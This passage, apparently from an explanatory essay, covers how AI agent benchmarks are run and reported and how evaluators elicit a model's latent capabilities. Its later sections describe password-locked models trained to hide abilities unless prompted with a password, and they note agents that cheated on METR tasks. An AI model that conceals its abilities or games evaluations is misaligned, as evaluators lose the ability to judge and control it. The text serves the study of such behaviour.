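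HAL also shows both scores when automatic and manual grading disagree. On CORE-Bench Hard, Kapoor and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code at 77.8% with automatic grading and 95.5% after manual grading, and they have declared the benchmark solved. They have stopped adding new models to HAL while they work on measuring reliability, so it is now more useful as an example of good reporting than as a guide to the best current model.

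A single point per system can still mislead, because it depends on the effort setting and the spending limit. Kapoor and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of HAL's 36 comparisons of higher and lower effort. Many of these differences may be chance, but they are a good reason to test several settings and draw a curve. Evaluators can sometimes get most of a curve from one set of runs. If the logs record what each attempt had cost when it finished, they can count how many would have succeeded under a lower limit. This only works if the model wasn't told its budget, since a model told it has little to spend may work differently.

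The curve's horizontal axis should use a unit that suits the claim. Buyers need to see costs in dollars, but researchers may prefer tokens because prices change for reasons unrelated to the model. For example, o3's price fell by 80% after its release. The choice of unit can affect the result. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight HAL benchmarks when measured in tokens, but for only one when measured in dollars. If evaluators publish input and output token counts separately, readers can work out the cost at current prices.

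### Keep the test tasks out of the tuning

The final score should come from tasks outside the development set used for tuning. Kapoor and colleagues propose in *AI Agents That Matter* that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more its test tasks should differ from its development tasks. New problems of the same kind are enough to test an agent built only for school mathematics, but an agent meant to handle websites in general needs to be tested on whole tasks, and preferably whole sites, that its developers have never seen. Only five of the 17 agent benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues examined had a suitable held-out set or planned one.

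Their example of the damage is STeP, which led the WebArena leaderboard with 35.8%. It contained hand-written rules for the benchmark's sites, such as reaching a profile page by adding the user's name to the web address. That rule works on WebArena's copy of Reddit but would fail if the site changed its addresses. This wasn't cheating, because STeP's developers set out to write rules for tasks they already knew, but a company looking for an agent to use on other sites could easily misread the score.

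### How many runs?

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores vary when the same set-up is run repeatedly. They tested three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures, running each combination ten times on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not make runs identical, because small differences in how the hardware does its arithmetic can still change a token. In one case, two attempts by Qwen3-32B to fix a bug began with the same 93 tokens. One then searched a single file and the other searched a whole directory, and only the one that searched the directory fixed the bug.

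If a score's standard deviation between runs is *σ*, the number of runs each system needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *δ* at the usual 5% significance level is

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²*σ*²/*δ*².

With the median *σ* of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference takes nine runs of each system and detecting a one-point difference takes 36.

These numbers apply only to claims about the same 500 tasks. Another 500 bugs of the same kind would give different scores, however many times the evaluator ran them. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calls this variation between sets of tasks "data noise" and the variation between runs "prediction noise". More runs reduce only prediction noise, but anyone making a claim about bug-fixing in general has to account for both.

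Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to divide effort between tasks and runs. With *n* tasks and *K* runs of each, the variance of a score is

(*V*(tasks) + *V*(runs)/*K*) / *n*,

where *V*(tasks) measures how much the model's chance of success varies between tasks, and *V*(runs) how much its result varies on a typical task. If chances of success are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, *V*(tasks) is 1/12 and *V*(runs) is 1/6. Going from one run to two then cuts the variance by a third, and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. After a few runs, adding tasks is usually the better investment.

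Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores, because this changes the model being tested. DeepSWE-preview's average score in nano-agent fell from 31.4% at its recommended temperature to 20.4% at temperature 0.

Repeated runs also show how dependable a system is, which matters to buyers. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends also measuring whether costs and methods vary between runs, since a user may need to set a budget or check how the agent reached its result.

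### Paired differences and intervals

When two systems attempt the same tasks, the evaluator should analyse the difference on each task. The paired formula for SmartGPT's 25 questions assumed one answer per question, but the method also works with averages over several runs. Let *dᵢ* be A's average score on task *i* minus B's, and let *d̄* be the mean of these differences over *n* tasks. The standard error is

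SE = √(Σᵢ(*dᵢ* − *d̄*)² / (*n*(*n* − 1))),

and the 95% interval is *d̄* ± 1.96 SE.

Pairing and averaging work best together. Wang gives the smallest difference that would be statistically significant between typical models with about 50% accuracy on HumanEval's 164 tasks:

| | One answer per task | Average of many answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 8 points | 2–4 points |

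Published tables rarely include results for each task. For single runs, Wang found that the paired standard error is usually close to √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the accuracy of either system and *n* is the number of tasks. For two systems near 80% on 500 tasks, this is 1.8 points, so a lead under 3.5 points, about two standard errors, is weak evidence that one system is better.

Related tasks need a further correction. DROP, a reading benchmark, has about 16 questions for each passage, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of them wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error of one model's score tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. The correction adds up the deviations within each group *g* before squaring them:

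SE = √(Σ_g (Σᵢ in _g_ (*dᵢ* − *d̄*))²) / *n*.

SWE-bench may need the same correction because its tasks come from only 12 projects, but the correction will be rough with so few groups.

Comparing many models creates more chances for a false result. Six models make 15 pairs, and if all six were equally good, a 5% test would still find 0.75 significant differences on average. The simplest remedy is to divide 5% by the number of pairs, which here gives a threshold of 0.33%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six open models on 1,497 exam questions and concluded that claims about their ranking need both paired tests and a correction like this.

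### Ranking systems is easier than ranking models

Even a precisely measured difference between two models in one scaffold may be a poor guide to which is better. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, using 29,923 attempts from HAL's nine benchmarks. The data cover 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model.

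The study calculated each ranking's reliability, which is the share (from 0 to 1) of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things ranked. For rankings of fixed systems, each a particular model in a particular scaffold, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 on every benchmark. For rankings of the underlying models, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. Model rankings are less reliable because they have to hold up in new scaffolds as well as on new tasks.

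For *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds, the reliability of a model ranking is

*σ*²(model) / [*σ*²(model) + *σ*²(model-task)/*t* + *σ*²(model-scaffold)/*s* + *σ*²(residual)/(*ts*)].

Each *σ*² is a variance on the log-odds scale, which expresses probabilities without an upper or lower limit. The model variance measures lasting differences between models. The model-task variance is large when different models are good at different tasks, and the model-scaffold variance is large when different scaffolds suit different models. The residual covers everything else, including luck, and Hardy and colleagues' statistical method fixes it at π²/3, or 3.29. A scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't appear in the formula because it leaves their order unchanged.

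Suppose the model variance is 1, the model-task variance 1 and the model-scaffold variance 0.8. Three designs then compare as follows:

| Design | Model-task term | Model-scaffold term | Residual term | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 scaffold, 100 tasks | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.033 | 0.54 |
| 1 scaffold, endless tasks | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 4 scaffolds, 25 tasks | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.033 | 0.79 |

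With 100 tasks, the error terms that more tasks could reduce are already tiny, so even unlimited tasks would raise reliability only from 0.543 to about 0.556. Using four scaffolds and 25 tasks takes the same 100 attempts per model but raises reliability to 0.79. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the scores would put two randomly chosen models in the right order about 76% of the time with one scaffold and 100 tasks, and about 85% of the time with four scaffolds and 25 tasks.

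The same data can rank systems almost perfectly. For systems, model-scaffold variance is part of what the evaluator wants to measure, and so are overall differences between scaffolds. If those differences have a variance of 0.5, and the variance from scaffolds suiting different tasks is 1, the reliability with 100 tasks is

(1 + 0.5 + 0.8) / [2.3 + (1 + 1 + 3.29)/100] ≈ 0.98.

HAL's benchmarks are much like this example. Hardy and colleagues estimate that adding an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by less than 0.1 on any of them. For Online Mind2Web, the web-browsing benchmark, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models do better on that benchmark with the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI's models do better with SeeAct, so the scaffold largely determines which company's models score higher.

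Using more benchmarks also helps if the claim is about agent tasks in general. Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of about 0.44 for one benchmark and 0.75 for the same total number of tasks spread across all nine. Running about 14 tasks from each would give 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with over $47,000 for running all of HAL.

These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark has results from only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how similarly two scaffolds would rank the same models. On Online Mind2Web they got 0.15, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 0.58. Rankings are also less reliable when the models are close in ability. Hardy and colleagues found absolute scores less reliable than rankings on every benchmark, which matters to a safety team that acts when a model passes a fixed threshold.

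### A disclosure checklist

Readers can judge a comparison only if they know how the evaluators ran it, and public code doesn't always contain everything. *Meta-Harness* describes a failed attempt to reproduce ForgeCode's 81.8% on Terminal-Bench 2 from its published code. A full report should:

- state the claim and whether it concerns models, systems or a technique;
- give each model's exact version, host, reasoning effort, temperature and output limit, and say whether another model answered any requests;
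- publish the scaffold's code and version, including its prompts, tools, web access, retries, stopping rule and treatment of old context;
- give the benchmark version and list any tasks left out, with reasons (OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure problems, according to Epoch AI);
- give the time, memory and processor limits (official Terminal-Bench 2.0 entries must keep the benchmark's own, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026));
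- describe the tuning, including the number of set-ups tried for each model and the tasks used;
- give the number of runs and say whether the score is an average, a vote or the best of several;
- name the grader's version, the share of attempts it graded and the treatment of errors;
- report input and output tokens, dollars, the date of the prices and the time taken;
- give the difference with its interval, the number of comparisons made, and the result for each task.

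Prompts and logs can contain test answers, so publishing them openly may contaminate the benchmark. HAL encrypts its logs so that web scrapers can't collect the answers.

### One comparison, from question to sentence

Suppose a research group wants to know whether Model A is better than Model B at fixing bugs. The numbers here are invented. The claim is about models, so the group plans to run both models in each of three scaffolds, none made by either model's developer. It collects 240 recent bugs, five from each of 48 projects. Eight projects form a development set, which the group uses to check that both models can use the tools and that no replies are cut off. It does no other tuning. The 200 bugs from the other 40 projects form the test set.

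With one attempt per task and accuracy around 63%, Wang's rule gives a standard error of 3.4 points, so the group could miss any difference under about seven. It therefore plans two runs in each scaffold, or six attempts per model on every task, with a limit of $1 per attempt. It also decides in advance to report the average difference over the three scaffolds. The results are:

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Scaffold 3 | Average |
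|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62% | 66% | 67% | 65% |
| Model B | 56% | 59% | 68% | 61% |
| Difference | +6 | +7 | −1 | +4 |

For each task, the group subtracts B's average over six attempts from A's. These differences have a standard deviation of 0.24, which gives a standard error of 0.24/√200, or 1.7 points. Grouping the tasks by project raises the standard error to 1.9 points. The 95% interval is therefore 4.0 ± 3.7 points, or 0.3 to 7.7.

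That interval accounts for variation across bugs and runs but not across scaffolds. To include scaffolds, the group treats the three differences (6, 7 and −1) as a sample. Their standard deviation is 4.4 points, and with so small a sample the 95% interval for the mean difference runs from about −7 to +15. Because this interval includes zero, the group can't conclude that A would beat B in a typical fourth scaffold.

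The group then uses its logs to work out the scores under lower spending limits:

| Limit per attempt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | 38% | 45% |
| $0.50 | 56% | 56% |
| $1.00 | 65% | 61% |

Model B is ahead at the lowest spending limit, perhaps because it works in fewer steps. The group can publish this: "On 200 recent bugs, with a limit of $1 per attempt, Model A solved 65% and Model B 61% on average across three named scaffolds (difference 4.0 points, 95% interval 0.3 to 7.7), but A did not lead in the third scaffold, and B led when the limit was $0.25." The results don't support the broader claim that Model A is better at fixing bugs.

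## Does a gain show an ability the model already had?

A fair comparison can show that a technique raised a score, but not whether the model could already do the tasks. When Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to their prompt, the GSM8K score of an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. The model's weights did not change, but that alone does not show that it already had the ability and that the old prompt had failed to bring it out. The weights also stay the same when someone connects a model to a search engine or accidentally leaves test answers in the prompt, and in those cases the gain can come from the added information.

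### Three readings of a gain

A gain may show an ability that the baseline score did not reflect. This explanation is most convincing when the technique supplies almost nothing. A five-word instruction contains no arithmetic, so the extra correct answers must have come from the model's own calculations. The 17 extra coding problems that GPT-5 solved in a scaffold designed for editing code may also reflect an ability it already had.

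A gain may instead show an ability of the whole system. DeepSeek-Coder-V2's score on SWE-bench Lite rose from 15.9% to 56% only because it had 250 attempts per problem and the benchmark's own tests to choose among them. The model wrote every fix, but a user without those tests would have 250 candidates and no good way to pick one.

A gain may instead be an artefact of format, leakage or tuning. With an automatically tuned scaffold, a small Qwen model correctly answered all 53 held-out research mathematics questions that had an option that gave away the answer, but only 22 of the other 71. These results don't show that the model had learned research mathematics or already knew it.

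Many gains come partly from abilities the model already had and partly from what the scaffolding adds. A customer who will run the whole system may not care how much comes from the model, but a safety team has to. Anyone who finds the right prompt can use a hidden ability, while only people who have a special tool can use an ability that depends on it.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists have a similar problem with infants and animals. They distinguish competence (what a creature knows) from performance (what it does on a particular occasion). Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that comparisons between people and machines need the same distinction. For example, native English speakers know the grammar of a sentence with too many nested clauses, but they get lost in it because they run out of memory.

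Babies drop their toys without seeming to take gravity into account. Psychologists tested whether they understand it in a way that didn't require good control of the hands. Infants watched puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated. They stared longer at the floating ones, which showed that they had knowledge their poor motor control had hidden.

Removing a constraint can also provide evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but that might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the syntax, which made it more likely that he lacked the capacity for language.

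MMLU's original procedure similarly constrained models by requiring a letter immediately after "Answer:". If a model does much better when it can write more before answering, the old score understated what it can do. If it still fails with that extra space, several different prompts and suitable tools, there is stronger evidence that it lacks the ability, although an untried prompt might still work.

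It isn't always clear what counts as a mere constraint. Li and colleagues proved that a network of fixed depth cannot do some long serial calculations unless it writes down intermediate steps, so no wording of the prompt would let it answer at once. It may still be able to do them in writing, just as many people can multiply six-digit numbers on paper but not in their heads. A claim about a capability therefore has to include the conditions, such as whether the model could write down intermediate steps.

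### What counts as having a capability?

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives working definitions of exhibiting and possessing a capability. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it does so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability. For example, if the task is to translate single words from French to English, a reasonable prompt can ask the model to imitate a professional translator but can't contain a French–English dictionary.

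The definition doesn't specify how reliable the good answers have to be. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability if the chance of success is above a threshold for a given computing budget, which rules out lucky guesses. If the threshold is 50%, a model that solves a problem on 5% of tries lacks the capability with one try, but a system that gives it 100 tries and a perfect checker succeeds 99.4% of the time. If the task is dangerous, even a 5% chance of success on a single try may be too high.

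A model's result on a single question is poor evidence that it has or lacks an ability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar questions, because one failure might come from unlucky sampling, ambiguous wording or an error in reading the model's answer.

Even reliable success doesn't show that a model has an ability if it succeeds by doing something else, as the Qwen model did on the research mathematics questions. Philosophers have long analysed human ability in terms of whether a person would succeed if she tried. It is debatable whether a language model tries to do anything, but evaluators can check whether its answers depend on the parts of the question that determine the correct answer. In the question about daps and baps, doubling the 42 baps should change the answer from 40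 to 80, while renaming the units should leave it at 40. A model that has memorised the answer will fail the first check, and one that relies on familiar wording may fail the second.

This also helps to explain why prompts differ in what they add. Let *a* be the share of questions on which the model attempts the intended task, and *s* its success rate on those questions. If everything else counts as wrong, then

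accuracy = *a* × *s*.

A model that attempts 60% of the questions and gets 90% of those right scores 54%. A clearer instruction that gets it to attempt every question could raise the score to 90% without making it any better at the task. Exemplars often work this way, by showing what kind of answer the evaluator wants. Chain-of-thought mostly raises accuracy on the questions the model attempts.

### Tests that tell the readings apart

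The three readings predict different results in further tests:

| Test | The model had the ability | The gain belongs to the system | The gain is an artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove what the technique supplies | Gain survives without added facts or tools | Gain goes when the tool, facts or extra calls go | Gain goes when the leak or trick goes |
| Use questions written after training | Gain survives | Gain survives if the tools still apply | Gain shrinks, unless the flaw recurs |
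| Try unrelated tasks that need the same skill | Gain carries over | Gain carries over where the tools are useful | Gain rarely carries over |
| Train the model lightly, without the technique | Similar score after very little training | Model alone usually falls short | No lasting gain on sound, fresh questions |

In the removal test, an evaluator removes one component at a time and leaves the rest of the set-up unchanged. Giving the same material to a much weaker model also helps. If a weak model with the dictionary translates as well as a strong one, most of the performance comes from the dictionary.

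New questions rule out memorised answers but not every artefact. The 53 held-out mathematics questions were new to the tuning program but still had the same telltale option. It is safer to have different people write the new questions, in a different format.

Testing on unrelated tasks shows how broadly a prompt or scaffold helps, but a gain can be real even if it is limited to one kind of task. For example, giving a model a calculator can improve its arithmetic without improving its translation. The test is most useful when a developer makes a broad claim, such as that a scaffold improves planning. If that claim is true, scores should also rise on planning tasks that the developer never used for tuning.

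Light training works on the principle that it should take much less data to bring out an existing ability than to teach a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this into a measurement. They go through the training examples in order and record how badly the model predicts each answer just before training on it. From each of these losses they subtract the average loss of the finished model on new examples. The sum is the excess description length:

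EDL = Σᵢ [ℓ(*θᵢ*₋₁; *xᵢ*, *yᵢ*) − *L*(*θ*\*)],

where ℓ is the loss on example *i* before the model learns from it, and *L*(*θ*\*) is the finished model's loss on test data. Measured in bits, EDL estimates how much useful information the model absorbed from the training answers.

Suppose two models both start with a loss of 2 bits per answer and end at 0.5. If the first model's loss drops to 0.5 after a single example, its EDL is 1.5 bits. If the second model's loss falls steadily over 100 examples, its EDL is about 75 bits. The first model needed only one example to improve, which suggests that it already had most of the ability.

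*Bits That Count* reports that in many cases a few bits from one example were enough to elicit much of a model's best performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap. Adjusting so few parameters is unlikely to have taught the model the whole skill.

A fast early gain during training may reflect only that the model has learned the answer format. Donoway and colleagues show that learning the format produces its own early drop in loss, separate from any new capability. An evaluator can reduce this problem by giving the baseline model clear format instructions and accepting any unambiguous answer. A trained model is also strictly a new model, so its success is only indirect evidence of what the original model could do.

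### A hidden ability known in advance

It is hard to tell how well a test for existing abilities works, because usually nobody knows whether the model already had the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained models to do well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the full ability without the password, and compared the result with how well the models did with it.

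Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, one demonstration often recovered most of it. Training on one group of problems also unlocked performance on others, and sometimes even abilities behind a different password. When only poor demonstrations were available, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) still recovered most of the ability, as long as the demonstrations weren't too poor and the evaluators could recognise a good answer.

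MMLU needed a few hundred training examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because multiple-choice answers are less informative and easier to memorise. The answer letter for a four-option question carries at most two bits of information, far less than a worked solution. So no fixed number of examples separates training that reveals an ability from training that teaches one.

Failure was even harder to interpret. Training on demonstrations that were often wrong, or that the model couldn't imitate well, left performance below the known level no matter how many demonstrations there were. On one task, explaining mistakes in code, even training on good reference answers didn't fully restore performance. An evaluator who saw only these results might have concluded that the model had reached its limit.

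*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared more methods on models with hidden abilities. According to a forum summary, fine-tuning worked best, and giving the model examples or writing the start of its reply worked reasonably well. Activation steering, which changes the model's internal signals while it runs, was not effective.

These experiments are a good check on elicitation methods, but an ability that researchers have deliberately hidden may be easier to recover than one that is scattered or half-formed. Fine-tuning also doesn't show what a model could do with new tools or a better scaffold.

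### From Medprompt to o1-preview

The history of Medprompt, Microsoft's combination of similar solved examples, written reasoning and votes, is a useful real case. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), in *From Medprompt to o1*, compared it with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They also made a new test from the Japanese licensing exam of February 2024, keeping 275 questions in the original Japanese:

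| Model and prompt | MedQA | Japanese exam, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no exemplars | 78.9% | |
| GPT-4 Turbo, five exemplars | 81.4% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4o, no exemplars | 84.4% | 92.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Medprompt | 90.2% | 92.7% |
| o1-preview, no exemplars | 96.0% | 98.2% |

The model changes at both steps as the MedQA score rises from 78.9% to 90.2% to 96.0%, so these scores alone don't establish that prompting brought out an ability and training then made it permanent, though that may be roughly right. The 81.4% is also uncertain as a baseline for GPT-4 Turbo, because a note to the table attributes the results in its column to the original release of GPT-4.

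The Japanese exam allows a cleaner comparison because it took place after the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo came out, so the model can't have trained on the questions. Medprompt raised its score from 240 correct answers to 255, removing 43% of the errors, compared with 47% on MedQA. Removing a similar share of errors on a new exam in another language is good evidence against leakage.

It is less clear whether the gain shows medical ability that GPT-4 Turbo already had or comes from the rest of the system. GPT-4 wrote the reasoning in the solved examples, which is evidence for the model's own ability. But Medprompt also searches a collection of questions with known answers, and a similar case may contain the fact the model needs. An evaluator could test this by replacing the similar examples with equally well-explained ones from unrelated parts of medicine. If most of the gain remained,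 the examples would be helping through their format and style of reasoning rather than the facts in them.

The o1-preview result doesn't settle the question either, because OpenAI trained that model to reason before answering. The result shows that a model can reach 96.0% without Medprompt, but not that GPT-4 could have. o1-preview was cheaper on MedQA than GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt. But Nori and colleagues estimate that higher scores still cost much more, at about $5 for the whole test with GPT-4o and a few exemplars (88%), $50 with GPT-4o and Medprompt (92%), and $500 with a vote over five o1-preview answers (96%).

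### Does a scaffold gain forecast the next model?

If a scaffold helps a model find correct solutions, a developer can collect the model's solutions, discard the wrong ones and train the next model on the rest. Nori and colleagues describe a method called STaR that does this with written reasoning. The next model may then produce similar solutions without a scaffold.

Some later models, with little or no scaffolding, have outscored earlier models that had much more help. By June 2025, o3 alone scored higher on the first version of ARC-AGI than Berman's and Greenblatt's program-writing systems had in 2024. Starace cites an estimate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 later solved 93.1% of a slightly reduced version of that benchmark in a very simple scaffold.

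But almost any score from 2024 now looks low, whether or not a scaffold produced it. A forecast would be more impressive if it identified which tasks were about to improve. Nori and colleagues' table allows a rough check, because it gives five-exemplar, Medprompt and o1-preview scores for nine medical tests. Medprompt and o1-preview usually gained most on the same tests, with a correlation of 0.79 between their gains. Much of this only reflects room for improvement, since neither can gain much on a test where the baseline is 95%. For the share of errors removed, the correlation falls to 0.50, which could easily be chance with nine tests. Both correlations are probably also too high, because the two gains are measured from the same baseline.

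There are clear misses as well:

- On MMLU's clinical knowledge questions, GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt scored 95.8% and the newer o1-preview only 93.6%. The difference is about six questions, so it may be chance, but the new model certainly didn't build on the earlier gain.
- Exemplars were a central part of Medprompt, yet giving o1-preview five of them significantly lowered its MedQA score. On other medical tests their effect was mixed and, on average, negative.
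- Philip's small SmartGPT tests suggested that GPT-4 could reach about 93% on MMLU. More than a year later, o1 scored 91.8%, although the exam's faulty questions may be partly to blame.

Voting, by contrast, still helped o1-preview on every medical benchmark that Nori and colleagues tried. So of Medprompt's three main parts, training built in the written reasoning, made the exemplars unhelpful and left voting useful. A team forecasting the next model from Medprompt's total gain could not have predicted this. A scaffold gain is better evidence that a certain score is reachable than of when a plain model will reach it or whether the same technique will still help.

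### Compute-equivalent gain

Another way to judge a technique is to ask how much extra training it would replace. Davidson and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain in four steps:

1. Measure the score *p* of a model trained efficiently with computing budget *C*.
2. Add the technique and measure the new score, *p*\*.
3. Estimate the training budget *C*′ that would reach *p*\* without the technique.
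4. Divide: the compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*.

Davidson and colleagues used the original PaLM results to estimate the gain from chain-of-thought. On GSM8K, the 62-billion-parameter model with chain-of-thought did better than the 540-billion-parameter model without it. Both were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger model used about 9 times as much training compute (540/62). Chain-of-thought therefore helped the smaller model at least as much as a roughly ninefold increase in training compute would have. Davidson and colleagues put the gain above ninefold on several benchmarks, with up to ten times the inference compute.

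Each token from the larger PaLM takes about nine times as much computing as one from the smaller, so a long answer from the small model takes only about as much computing as a short one from the large model. Chain-of-thought prompting therefore avoids training the larger model, but it doesn't reduce the computing needed to answer.

The figure of 9 is probably too high for other models. Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, so extra training compute looked less useful than it should have. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains with data from more recent models.

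The measure also depends on how steeply scores rise with training. If ten times the compute adds 10 points to a benchmark, a 3-point gain is worth about 2 times the compute (10^0.3), but if it adds only 1 point, the same gain is worth 1,000 times the compute. For one mathematics model, Davidson and colleagues' simple formula values special training data plus majority voting at 1.2 million times the compute on MATH and 6 times on GSM8K. They consider some of these estimates implausibly high. If a model can't do a task at all without tools, no amount of extra training gives a meaningful comparison.

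Even a sound estimate applies only to the benchmark it came from. Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, had a gain equivalent to more than 20 times the training compute on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. It gained nothing on translation, although one of its tools was a translator. Training with 20 times the compute would usually improve a model across a wide range of tasks, including many that nobody thought to test, so it would be wrong to call Toolformer equivalent to a model trained that way.

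### Why safety evaluators treat scores as lower bounds

If a model fails a dangerous task, the evaluators may not have found the right prompt or scaffold. Hofstätter and colleagues note that people have sometimes brought out hidden abilities long after a model's release. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best available techniques and treating the result as a lower bound. They also recommend adding a safety buffer, so that protective measures begin before a model reaches a worrying level of ability.

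For example, Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a task as passed if the model succeeded on 10% of tries, and a threshold as met if it passed half the tasks. The 10% bar is less cautious than it may seem, because someone with 20 independent tries at that rate would succeed at least once 88% of the time.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two common ways of doing such tests. Evaluators can prompt and scaffold a "helpful-only" model, a version that doesn't refuse requests, which is convenient because they can use the same model for many tests. Or they can fine-tune a model for each dangerous task, which takes separate work every time. The password experiments suggest that fine-tuning will often reveal more of a model's ability, at least with good demonstrations.

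*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers should publish the lower bound together with the elicitation conditions, so that others know what the developers did and didn't test. This matters most for open-weight models, because the developer loses control of them on release and has to do its elicitation beforehand. The paper also admits that its argument supports restricting access, because keeping a model behind an interface is a reasonable precaution if the developer can't tell how much others will get out of it.

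METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025, shows what this looks like in practice. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget until then, and found only modest benefits beyond 5 million. It then checked whether other choices had made the model look weaker than it was:

| Set-up | Time horizon (task length at 50% success) |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2 h 42 min (95% interval 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min) |
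| Without seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| Counting attempts that cheated as successes | 3 h 50 min |
| OpenAI's Codex scaffold, preliminary | Under 1 h |

METR couldn't run Codex on exactly the same tasks, so the last row is only a rough comparison, but it does show that a developer's own product isn't always the best way to draw out its model's abilities. METR also asked OpenAI to confirm that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically and had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities. METR did not independently verify OpenAI's assurances, so its conclusion depends partly on them.

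Evaluators often put more effort into eliciting some models' abilities than others'. Starace reports that METR, for its main paper on time horizons, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and did less for the others. All the results can be valid lower bounds, but some are closer than others to the model's real limit, so part of an apparent difference between models could come from the tuning.

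Starace used Inspect, an open-source evaluation program, for all three scaffolds in the GAIA study. Inspect is developed by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Shared software makes it easier for other evaluators to repeat a test with a new scaffold. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the Institute follows trends across models and elicitation methods and treats each benchmark result as a snapshot in time.

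A raw score is a lower bound on what the model can do only if the successes are genuine. Leaked answers, cheating or a lenient grader can raise the score above the model's actual ability, which is why METR re-marked clear cases of cheating as failures. Luck can also raise it, so the lower end of METR's interval is a safer lower bound than its main estimate.

Benchmark tasks can also be easier than the work they represent. METR has found that agents rarely do as well in messy real settings as on its tests. For example, some agents could solve hour-long programming tasks but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. METR therefore treats its benchmark estimates as rough upper bounds on real-world ability, even though better elicitation might raise the benchmark scores.
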